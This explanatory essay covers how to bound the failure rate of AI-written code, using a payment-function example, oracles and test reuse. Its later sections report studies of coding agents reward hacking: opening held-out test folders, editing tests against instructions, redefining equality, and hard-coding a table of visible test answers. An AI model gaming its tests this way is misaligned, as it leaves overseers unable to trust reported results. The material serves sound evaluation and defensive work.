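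A tool can do this counting without anyone reading the code, so the payment company could easily add it, but it would not have caught the dinar fault. The same lines of code handle dollars and dinars, so they run as often in Kuwait as elsewhere, and the method would predict no change. Bishop acknowledges that failures can become more common without any change in how often the code runs. The method works best for faults in code that seldom runs, and it can miss a fault that consists of a missing special case.

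### Similar inputs in a row

The order of a program's inputs can also make its record misleading, even when they are the right inputs in the right proportions. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, mapped 30 faults in two reactor-shutdown programs and found that each affected a connected region of inputs rather than scattered points. A real reactor's temperature and pressure change only slightly from one reading to the next, so a program that has just worked correctly will probably work on the next reading too. The longer it runs, the further its inputs may have drifted from the faulty region.

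Bishop simulated a fault covering 10% of all inputs. With independent random inputs, a program with this fault gives an average of nine correct results before failing. When each input differed from the last by at most 3% of the range, a program that had already survived 100 steps survived more than 1,000 further steps on average, and this figure eventually passed 5,000. Someone who treated 5,000 such steps as independent tests would claim a pfd below about one in 1,700 for a program that fails on one input in ten.

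Failures of this kind occur in bursts and are more likely when conditions change quickly. In an aircraft, for example, they are more likely during an aborted landing than in level flight. Bishop therefore suggests testing with larger steps between inputs than the system will meet in service, so that the tests cross more of the input range in the same time.

Invoices have a milder version of the problem. Last month's 30,000 invoices may have come from only 40 suppliers, each of which always fills in its invoices the same way. If a fault depends on how a supplier fills in the invoice, the 30,000 invoices amount to about 40 tests, and the company learns little from them about the next supplier it takes on.

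### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A pfd does not predict how often software will fail when someone picks inputs in order to cause failures. If a dishonest supplier discovers that dinar invoices are overpaid tenfold, every invoice from that supplier will be in dinars, even if dinars made up only one invoice in 100,000 during testing. Ladkin makes the same point about maintenance mode, which an insider who knows the right combination could use to keep the software out of action almost continuously.

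An attacker who has a copy of the software and can recognise a wrong answer can find rare faults without much difficulty. Suppose the function has a pfd of one in a billion. The company needs 50 minutes on 1,000 cores to confirm this. An attacker with the same computers would find a failing input in about 17 minutes on average, even by trying invoices drawn at random from the ordinary mix.

The company could add known attacks to its profile, but the tests would then only estimate how well the function resists old attacks, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. Where inputs may be hostile, the company has to show that no harmful input exists or that an attacker cannot submit one. Random testing can show that no harmful input exists only when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. The company can also use controls outside the function to help stop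 attackers from submitting harmful inputs, such as accepting invoices only from suppliers it has checked and capping what the function may pay without approval.

### Software that remembers

Suppose the function now stores past invoices so that it can catch duplicates. Whether it pays the right sum may then depend on every invoice it has processed since it started. Even if only the last ten matter, with 1,000 kinds of invoice there are 10³⁰ possible histories.

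In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) consider a client who wants to run a safety function on an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours on record. They argue that a single input to an operating system is the whole sequence of events between startup and shutdown. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice, so they doubt anyone could show that future use will match the recorded use.

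They go too far in saying that exactly the recorded sequences must occur again. A random sample of histories can support a claim about untested histories, just as a poll can support a claim about voters who weren't polled. But the two practical difficulties are real. When no sequence repeats, it is very hard to check that past and future sequences come from the same distribution. Long runs also mean fewer trials. If each run lasts a month, 100 million hours contain only about 137,000 trials.

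Testers can build realistic sequences of actions one step at a time. TMAP's *Statistical usage, Operational profiles and Load profiles*, part of a guide to software testing, describes a profile that gives the probability of each action in each condition the system can be in. A program uses these probabilities to pick an action, works out the resulting condition, and repeats until the sequence is long enough. According to the guide, a sound estimate needs so many long sequences that producing them by hand is practically impossible.

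Moving the memory out of the part under test is often easier. Ladkin describes a safety function that must act when a temperature rises too fast, so it has to store earlier readings. Engineers can split it into a part that computes the rate of rise and a part that only compares the rate with a limit. The second part has no memory, so testers can treat each of its decisions as a separate trial. Similarly, the company could keep the list of past invoices in its own database and pass it to the function each time. The tests must then include realistic lists, but each test is independent of the one before.

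### Finding a profile for new AI-written code

Code that an agent has just written has no usage record. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, noted that earlier systems can provide little evidence about new kinds of software, and that success in one setting is usually weak evidence of success in another, even a similar one. A wrong answer can depend on a single detail of the input, as in the dinar example.

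The payment function may, however, be taking over an old task from a clerk or an earlier program, and the company may have kept the invoices. If it draws test invoices at random from that archive, it reproduces the mix of currencies, amounts and discounts, including combinations nobody would have thought to list, without anyone having to write a profile. The archive is itself a sample, so if 30,000 archived invoices include none in dinars, the company can be 95% confident only that dinars made up less than one invoice in 10,000. The archive also omits anything the old process rejected, and people may use a faster system differently.

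When there is no archive, a team can ask a language model to write realistic test inputs. The proportions then reflect what the model has learned about invoices in general, not this company's suppliers, and any kind of invoice the model leaves out is never tested. StrongDM's imitation services have a similar limitation because they are based on public documentation, which describes what a service can do but not how often customers do it. Inputs written by a model are useful for finding faults, but a count of passes on them supports a pfd claim only to the extent that someone has compared their mix with real use.

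Agents often report other figures that look like measures of reliability. One is coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests ran. A few dollar and yen invoices might run every line of the payment function and give 100% coverage but still miss the dinar fault, which lies in code that the agent never wrote. Another is the number of inputs tried in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin crashed many standard Unix programs this way. A fuzzer usually looks for crashes, so a billion inputs without one are weak evidence that the program's sums are right, and few of those inputs would resemble a real invoice.

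Unread code may also respond to inputs that nobody has listed. This can happen even when developers know their own code. Ladkin reports a case in which developers had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that their software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

The most direct way to get the right invoices and surroundings is to run the function alongside the existing process, on live invoices and on the machine where it will work, without letting it pay anyone. At 50 invoices an hour, collecting the 30,000 passes needed to claim a pfd below one in 10,000 would take 25 days.

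## Deciding whether each output is right

During those 25 days, someone or something has to decide whether each of the 30,000 sums is right. The zero-failure bound assumes that all 30,000 answers are right, but the company knows only that its test oracle accepted them.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the oracle problem. In their terms, an oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A claim about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on soundness. An incomplete oracle raises false alarms, which take time to investigate but don't make the claim too strong.

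### What each kind of oracle can miss

The most direct way to check outputs is to compare them with a list of expected answers. An accountant who needs a minute per invoice can work out the answers for 300 invoices in five hours and 30,000 in 500 hours, but 13 million would take over a century of working days. Expected answers can also be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a public programming exercise that asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The exercise gives 4 as the example answer for 5, but 4 factorial is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

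A reference program, such as the one the company used before, supplies answers as fast as a computer can run it. Comparing its answers with the new program's misses any fault the two share. If the old program also divides every currency into hundredths, their outputs will match on every yen invoice and the comparison won't reveal the error.

Testers without a second source of answers can check properties that every right answer must have. For example, the payment should never be negative or exceed the amount invoiced. The upper limit exposes the function's tenfold overpayment of dinar invoices, but both checks miss the fault on yen invoices, where the function pays only a hundredth of what it owes.

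Testers can also check relations between outputs, a method called metamorphic testing. With a percentage discount, doubling the invoice should double the payment. Both currency faults pass this check, because a sum that is always wrong by the same factor still doubles. Converting a dollar invoice into another currency at the day's rate should leave the payment's value almost unchanged. Checking this relation exposes both faults, but only if someone thinks of currencies when choosing the relations.

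People can judge an answer without working it out themselves. A clerk would probably notice a 100-yen payment on a 10,000-yen invoice, but might accept a 2% discount where the contract gives 2.5%. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked rules that a tool had inferred about Java programs and misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

A judging model can read invoices and contracts written in ordinary language and check far more of them than a clerk can. StrongDM uses one to compute its satisfaction score, but McCarthy gives no error rate for it. False alarms matter more for a score like this. If the judge wrongly rejects 4% of good results, a perfect product scores 96.0% and one that fails once in 1,000 uses scores 95.9%. Nobody can tell the two apart from the score unless someone checks the rejections.

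Any of these oracles can also check the wrong thing. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, describes a function that tries to save data and returns "ok" whether or not the save worked. An oracle that checks only the return value accepts it every time, whereas Roy's check of account balances would catch the equivalent fault in trading software. Parris ran a scanner for such concealed failures and related patterns on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It flagged 0.435 serious cases per AI file and 0.242 per human file, although some flagged patterns may be intentional.

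### How missed failures weaken the claim

Suppose the function has a pfd of p, and the oracle misses each failure at random with probability u. One test then reveals a failure with probability p(1 − u), and the chance that n tests reveal none is

$$\bigl(1-p(1-u)\bigr)^n.$$

This is the zero-failure formula with p(1 − u) in place of p. After n passes, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

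$$p \le \frac{3}{n(1-u)}.$$

| Share of failures missed at random | Pfd bound after 30,000 passes | Passes needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,000 | 33,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 60,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 |

More tests can make up for an oracle that misses failures at random. If it misses half of them, the company needs 26 million passes instead of 13 million to claim one wrong payment in ten years. Running that many tests takes about seven hours on one core.

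The result is very different if the oracle always misses one kind of failure. Suppose the company uses its old program as the reference, and that program has the same yen fault. For yen invoices u is 1, and the formula gives no bound however many tests the function passes. If b is the share of invoices that the oracle cannot judge, the most the company can claim is

$$\text{pfd} \le \frac{3}{n} + b.$$

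If one invoice in 2,000 is in yen, 13 million passes support a pfd of about 0.0005. That allows a wrong payment every 40 hours, although the tests seemed to rule out more than one every ten years. The company can claim even this bound only if it knows that yen invoices are the problem. If it doesn't know what its oracle misses, b could be anything up to 1.

In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) found that testers can still claim a very low pfd when some failures are missed, but that the missed failures can limit their confidence in the claim. As with a mistake in the test harness, passing more tests does not make it less likely that the function has a fault its oracle always misses. They concluded that very high confidence requires assumptions about error detection that are unlikely to hold in practice.

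### Tests that an agent writes

An agent that writes a function usually writes tests for it too. If the agent reads payment code that wrongly treats yen as having hundredths before it writes a test, it may use the same mistake to work out the expected answer. The test then passes because of the fault, and will fail if anyone fixes the code.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues asked 11 language models to write tests for correct and incorrect versions of programs. Tests written from correct code were 57% more accurate and detected 24% more bugs than tests written from incorrect code. On real-world code, tests written from the incorrect version were 47% worse at detecting bugs. Giving the models a description of what the code should do improved bug detection by 34%, so the company should at least supply its payment rules with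 the code.

Filtering the tests can make the problem worse. Bhati counts a system at Meta among the strongest industrial examples because it recommends a generated test only after objective checks. In one evaluation, 75% of the tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. Requiring a test to pass is sensible for protecting existing behaviour, but if a new function had a yen fault, the same rule would discard any test that expected the right sum.

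Other tests check very little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. In all five models that wrote enough tests to compare, statements that printed a value outnumbered assertions, which fail the test if a condition is false. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and five assertions on the issues it solved. A printed value helps the agent while it is working, but the agent has to read and judge it, and rerunning the test does not repeat that judgement. Asking four of the models to write more or fewer test files changed the number of issues each solved by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant.

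The tests that agents contribute to open-source projects look better. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared them with human-written tests and found a smaller gap than its authors had expected. It classed about 15% of the agents' assertions as weak.

Tests can also be too strict. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), tests written by a model rejected 68% of one model's correct patches and 81% of another's, often because they checked for details of one solution. Loosening the tests lowered these rejection rates by 34 and 32 percentage points, but the share of wrong patches that passed rose by 16 and 18 points. Another model decided which patches were correct, so the figures include its errors.

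### Models as judges of code

Farrag gave six current models short Python and Java programs with written requirements, and asked whether each program met them. The models read the code instead of judging its outputs. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked for a verdict alone, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix any problem.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the study that Farrag repeated, older models accepted an average of 11.5% of the faulty programs and rejected 42% of the correct ones. Scored the same way, the newer models accepted 6.8% and rejected 15%. The remaining difference came largely from correcting the benchmark, whose oracle was faulty. For 533 of its program pairs, the test code defined assertions but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 labelled faulty. Once Farrag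 made the assertions run, none of the faulty ones passed. Farrag then excluded programs whose labels disagreed with the strongest available tests. Even so, 79 of the 424 programs still labelled correct gave wrong answers on valid inputs, some only at the limits of a number's range.

A judge that can run code may still not test the submitted program. Farrag also tried a coding agent that could execute Python. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fixed version and ran only that.

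An error rate of 1% is impressive, but it is an average over many planted faults in short exercises. The judge might miss 1% of failures of every kind, which would barely affect the company's claim, or it might miss every failure of one rare kind. The payment function may have only one fault, and the average does not show whether the judge would recognise it.

### Patches that passed and were still wrong

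Coding benchmarks supply many examples of oracle error because thousands of patches have gone through the same tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 patches that passed their task's tests but failed on a counterexample that anyone could run. The paper added 493 tests, which caught 264 of the patches. Most of the tasks that got no new tests had no other correct patch against which to check that a new test was fair.

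Stronger tests still reject some correct work and accept some incorrect work. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) took 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework, that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A stronger set of tests failed 60 and passed 30. When the authors checked these results, they found that eight of the 60 failed patches were correct, seven of which had been rejected over details that the issue never specified. Three of the 30 passing patches were wrong on inputs that neither set of tests included.

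Sometimes the task itself is unclear. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect patches that passed all of the developers' own tests, and attributed them partly to vague issue descriptions. Bhati reports that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions.

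METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the SWE-bench Verified tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing who wrote them. They would have refused about half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for how often they refused human patches that their projects had accepted. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt and no feedback, and METR does not take the result as a limit on what such agents could do.

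Only some of the patches in this half behaved wrongly, by failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, and these affect the pfd. Maintainers refused others for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. A payment function that repeats its currency rules in 40 places can still return the right sum every time. It will be harder to change safely when a currency is redenominated, but an oracle that checks only outputs cannot distinguish it from a tidy version. Test results therefore provide no evidence of maintainability, and a team that plans to keep changing its code has to assess that separately.

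### Misleading checks on a healthcare platform

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe how someone without formal software training used agents to build and run a healthcare platform. One agent wrote the code, while others reviewed it and audited the system. The operator tried changes in a private copy and approved each release, which let her judge visible features such as web pages. For hidden features, such as backups, she depended on reports from software, and she found that tests, monitors and reviewing agents could all mislead her.

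Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. If all the steps had completed but the backup was unusable, the monitors could not have detected the problem, however often they ran. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks did not lower the rate. The payment company would have the same problem if its function hung on every yen invoice and its report counted only invoices for which the function returned a result.

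The most damaging incident was a false alarm in which a monitor wrongly flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, disrupting the platform. False alarms do little harm only when a person decides how to respond to them.

The study covers one platform and one operator, so it cannot show how common these problems are. But the operator's response is useful to any team. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She had the agents recreate known failures and confirm that the corresponding tests failed.

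### Testing the oracle

Mutation testing does this systematically. A tool makes many copies of a program, plants a small fault in each, and counts how many the tests catch. The payment company could have an agent produce 300 faulty versions of the function, with errors in rounding, discounts, dates and currencies. If its tests and oracle expose all 300, it can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1% of faults drawn from the same source. This result applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones, so it would not cover currency faults if none had been planted.

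Property-based testing makes it practical to check the outputs for millions of inputs. The tester writes down a property, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that violates it. But passes count towards a pfd claim only if the inputs come from the company's own mix of invoices.

A separate agent can also write tests from the specification before it sees the code, so that it cannot copy expected answers from a faulty program. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried this on three small services with 46 planted faults. Tests by the agent that built the services caught 85.1% of the faults on average. A fresh copy of the same model wrote tests from the specification, then added more after reading the code, and its tests caught 95.4%. One service was not supposed to charge a customer twice for a retried payment, even after the customer logged in again. The builder had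 implemented this rule correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed a planted fault that broke it. The fresh copy's tests caught that fault and a similar one in six of ten chances.

The builder's programs were all correct, so the study measures only the detection of planted faults. Both agents used the same model and could still misread the specification in the same way. Sion and April also found that a mistake in their own harness accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. They discovered it because a builder refused to change correct code and explained that the harness was calling the tests incorrectly. Tests that were themselves wrong made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of those the verifiers wrote.

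These methods are strong evidence that testers can improve an oracle and measure some of its weaknesses. They work best when at least one source of answers is independent of the code. For the payment function, an accountant who hasn't seen the code or its answers could work out one invoice in each of its 20 currencies in about 20 minutes. That would expose the yen fault, which 13 million comparisons with the old program would miss.

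## When the AI has been optimised against the tests

Once the accountant's 20 invoices have exposed the yen fault, the company will naturally give them to the coding agent and ask for a correction. The corrected function will then pass all 20, but those passes are very weak evidence about its probability of failure on demand (pfd). The zero-failure bound assumes that a function with a pfd of p fails each test with probability p. That assumption doesn't hold here, because a function that the agent has revised until it passes a test will pass that test whatever its pfd is.

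A randomly drawn invoice is a fair test of any function whose author knew nothing about the invoice, but only until the test result influences the code.

### Five fast kernels that failed an audit

In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of graphics-chip programmers, held a competition for fast QR factorisation. QR factorisation splits a matrix into two simpler ones whose product is the original, and is a common step in fitting models to data. Contestants submitted kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. The organisers' checker ran each kernel on 22 test cases and on another 12 that it also timed. It required every value in an answer to be finite and two measures of error to stay within set limits. The winner was the fastest kernel that passed every check. It ran 107 times faster than the baseline, a standard NVIDIA routine.

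*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) audited the five highest-ranked kernels on 1,050 cases, using the organisers' generator to make the cases and the same checker to judge the answers. All five kernels failed some cases, while the baseline passed every one. The last column below gives the chance that a kernel with the audited failure rate would pass 34 independent cases.

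| Kernel | Failures in 1,050 cases | Failure rate | Chance of passing 34 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 155 | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| 2nd | 46 | 4.4% | 22% |
| 3rd | 327 | 31.1% | 1 in 320,000 |
| 4th | 3 | 0.3% | 91% |
| 5th | 357 | 34.0% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Baseline | 0 | 0% | 100% |

These chances are only a rough guide, because the competition and the audit weight the inputs differently. The audit gives equal weight to ten families of matrices, whereas seven of the competition's 12 timed cases came from one family, dense matrices. A kernel that handles dense matrices well and the others badly would do much better in the competition than in the audit. But a leaderboard run uses between one and 50 inputs per case, so the winner's clean record may cover many more than 34 inputs, which would make such a record even less likely.

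Selection is a better explanation than luck. The leaderboard ranks only kernels that passed, and contestants had many chances to produce one. The contestant sankalp writes in *Auto-research with codex* that the organisers allowed practically unlimited submissions and gave feedback for each matrix size. Working with a coding agent, sankalp made over 1,500 submissions in 14 days and finished 12th of 183. The maker of the fifth-ranked kernel described nearly 2,000 experiments in 15 days.

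Contestants also had a reason to trade accuracy for speed. Sankalp kept asking which numerical tricks would "exploit the precision slack", meaning the error that the checker allows. Sankalp's kernel was not in the audit, but any kernel tuned this way has little margin left for inputs harder than those in the competition. The fourth-ranked kernel had the fewest failures. It appears to have used a standard routine for at least 311 of the audit's inputs, and all three of its failures came from its own faster methods.

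Fountoulakis and colleagues read the code and found that four of the five kernels also detect the generator's constructions and run special code for them. This competition was not unusual. Of the 20 leading kernels they audited from four competitions that summer, 18 passed every timed case in their own competition but failed on further inputs.

### The price of another attempt

The company can allow for repeated attempts by running more tests. Let a be the accepted error, the chance the company will take of approving a function whose pfd is above p (0.05 for 95% confidence). If the agent writes one such function without any knowledge of the tests, the chance that the function passes n of them is at most e^(−pn), so the zero-failure bound requires ln(1/a)/p passed tests.

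Now let the agent write m functions without learning any results, and let the company try them all on the same n invoices. Each bad function has a chance of at most e^(−pn) of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most m times that. To keep it below a, the company needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/a)}{p}.$$

For a claim of one failure in 10,000, testing 1,500 functions raises the requirement from 30,000 passed tests to 103,000. Even a million functions would raise it to only 168,000.

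Feedback can cost far more. If the agent learns one bit after each attempt, such as pass or fail, it can write one function after a pass and a different one after a fail. Each of those can lead to two more, so after ten rounds there are about 1,000 functions that the agent might submit next. The company needs enough tests to catch every bad function among them, because the results can steer the agent towards one that these particular tests miss. With b bits of feedback in each of m rounds, there are at most 2^(mb) possible functions, and the requirement becomes

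$$n \ge \frac{m\,b\,\ln 2 + \ln(1/a)}{p}.$$

This reasoning comes from research on holdout data, which analysts set aside to check a model and then often reuse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that if earlier results reveal k bits about the data, the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2^k.

The competition suggests realistic values for m and b. The matrices came in seven sizes, so reporting only pass or fail for each size would give seven bits.

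| Attempts and feedback | Passed tests for 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 30,000 |
| 1,500 attempts, no feedback | 103,000 |
| 1,500 attempts, one bit each | 10.4 million |
| 1,500 attempts, seven bits each | 73 million |

The payment company could run even 73 million tests if a computer checked the answers, since they would take about 20 hours on one core at a millisecond each.

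The tester can avoid most of the extra tests by returning only pass or fail and accepting the first function that passes. Every result before that is a fail, so only one sequence of results can lead to each attempt. The 1,500 attempts involve 1,500 possible functions, and 103,000 tests are enough. The figure of 10.4 million applies when the agent keeps working after a pass, as contestants do when they want a faster kernel.

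*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to AI systems that keep improving themselves. Its method, REUSE, compares up to eight proposed changes with the current system on a fixed test set. It reports only which change it accepted, if any, and divides the tolerated error among all the histories of acceptances that could have occurred. If it has accepted three changes in 199 rounds, there are about 660 million such histories. The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of histories, so allowing for these adds about a twentieth as many tests as allowing for every possible sequence of results.

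In 200-round experiments on a classification task, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements. All the changes accepted with REUSE were real improvements, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The experiments used a small language model and a single dataset, so they are better evidence that REUSE works than of how often other systems go wrong.

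### Why reuse often does less harm

These formulas guarantee protection against any agent, even one that uses all the feedback it gets to find gaps in the tests. Ordinary developers seem to do much less damage. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, which found little evidence of severe overfitting to the reused test data. When researchers rebuilt well-known image benchmarks with fresh data, accuracy changed, but the models' relative progress stayed largely the same.

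A common explanation for why benchmarks stay reliable under repeated use is that developers mainly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far. Allouah and Duchi show that this protects a benchmark less well when it reports many scores, because many more submissions can then be the best on at least one of them. If the number of scores is fixed, the number of test items needed to track the best score among k models grows only with the logarithm of k. Once the number of scores reaches roughly the logarithm of k, the number of test items needed in the worst case grows with the square root of k.

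They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random combinations of existing models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When they received feedback on each task separately, the final entry came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When they received only the overall score, this happened in 49%. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. A coding agent that makes 1,500 attempts and gets separate results for each matrix size probably has more opportunity to overfit to its tests than most Kaggle contestants had.

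A short artifact provides another safeguard, which works even if the agent has seen every test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this idea to AI research agents, measuring length roughly by the number of tokens (the pieces of text that language models process). Suppose the payment function compresses to two kilobytes, or about 16,000 bits. It could then be any of about 2^16,000 functions. Putting 16,000 bits in place of mb in the same formula shows that a claim of one failure in 10,000 requires 111 million passed tests, which a thousand cores could run in about two minutes. A function this short has no room to store the answers to that many invoices, so the safeguard works as long as the function cannot look them up elsewhere or interfere with the test harness.

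### When good candidates are rare

Fresh tests prevent the agent from learning the answers, but most of the functions that pass can still be bad. For example, an agent might keep writing payment functions until one passes 200 fresh invoices. If 1% of its functions never fail and the other 99% each have a pfd of one in 100, the results for 10,000 functions would look like this:

| | Written | Expected to pass 200 tests |
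|---|---|---|
| Good functions | 100 | 100 |
| Bad functions | 9,900 | 1,326 |

Of the 1,426 that pass, 1,326 are bad. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single function:

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.99^{200}}{0.99 \times 0.99^{200} + 0.01} \approx 0.93.$$

The agent needs seven attempts on average to produce a function that passes, and the company may see only the last one. Passing the company's original 300 invoice tests would lower the probability that the function is bad to only 83%. This is compatible with the 95% confidence those tests support, because bad functions outnumber good ones by 99 to one. The function would have to pass about 750 tests to lower the probability to 5%.

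The result depends heavily on the share of good functions. If 90% of the agent's functions were good, a function that passed 200 tests would have only a 1.5% chance of being bad.

### How often agents exploit tests

Selection alone can produce bad functions that pass the tests, even when the agent has no intention to mislead anyone. Agents also sometimes satisfy a test in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

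In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured one form of it in 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. They put each task's held-out tests and reference solution in a folder the agent could open, and software recorded every access. The table gives the share of runs in which five leading models used the folder.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
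|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column matters most in practice, because a team can forbid cheating in general but cannot name a leak it doesn't know about. The first column is harder to interpret, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them, and an agent might reasonably treat them as part of the task material. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, but a team that accepts work solely on test results might never read that message.

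How often a model cheats depends on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models on two other benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 used the folder most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

The high cheating rates on *ImpossibleBench* partly reflect its design. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the written requirements, so an agent could pass only by violating those requirements. They told agents to follow the requirements and stop if the tests conflicted with them. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or changed what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded. Across the models they tried, allowing several submissions with feedback raised success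 on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on a set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

Training can make cheating more common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment where they could cheat, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises. It found that, in the worst case, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

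### A compiler that could not compile

Work can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones mainly for reasons other than cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 substantial programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as they liked. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real use would, without adding any requirements.

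Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

One agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form that a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

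Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results could not use columns from joined tables. "Reward hacking" is too broad a label for the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores, though Zhao and colleagues use it that way. As *Countdown-Code* points out, passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself show that a model cheated. Combining features can be harder than building them separately. Whatever its cause, the gap shows how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

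Making the visible tests more thorough had mixed results. When agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 percentage points to nine, but the gap for the compiler rose by 25. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either.

### Keeping tests fair

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from copying their answers. Zhong and colleagues found that this reduced cheating to nearly zero, partly because an agent is unlikely to guess the deliberately wrong answer that a test requires without seeing it. Hiding the tests also reduced success on the original tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored that success, but some agents still wrote special code for particular tests.

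Hidden tests must also be out of the AI's reach. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that stronger barriers around the tests and the agent's files cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, with no significant change in task success. But it is hard to know when such barriers are complete. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses one model to attack the tests, another to repair them, and a third to confirm that an honest solution still passes. Blocking one exploit often led the attacking model to another, and many tasks had several exploits. The reduction to 0.8% in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is therefore encouraging, but it covers only the exploits that the models tried.

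Fresh tests give stronger evidence, because an agent cannot store answers to inputs that did not exist when it wrote the code. But drawing new inputs from the same generator only shows how the artifact handles inputs of that kind. The audit of the QR kernels was informative because they failed on such inputs. A kernel that detected all the generator's constructions and handled them correctly could pass any number of new cases and still fail on a customer's matrices. This is one reason Fountoulakis and colleagues want formally proved error bounds as well as tests. Random sampling will also usually miss a fault that only one rare input triggers.

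The payment company's own invoices are still its best source of fresh tests. It can divide them into working tests, which the agent may see and reuse freely, and holdout tests on a machine the agent cannot reach. Storing tests outside the codebase, as StrongDM often does with its scenarios, is not enough if the agent keeps using the results to revise its work.

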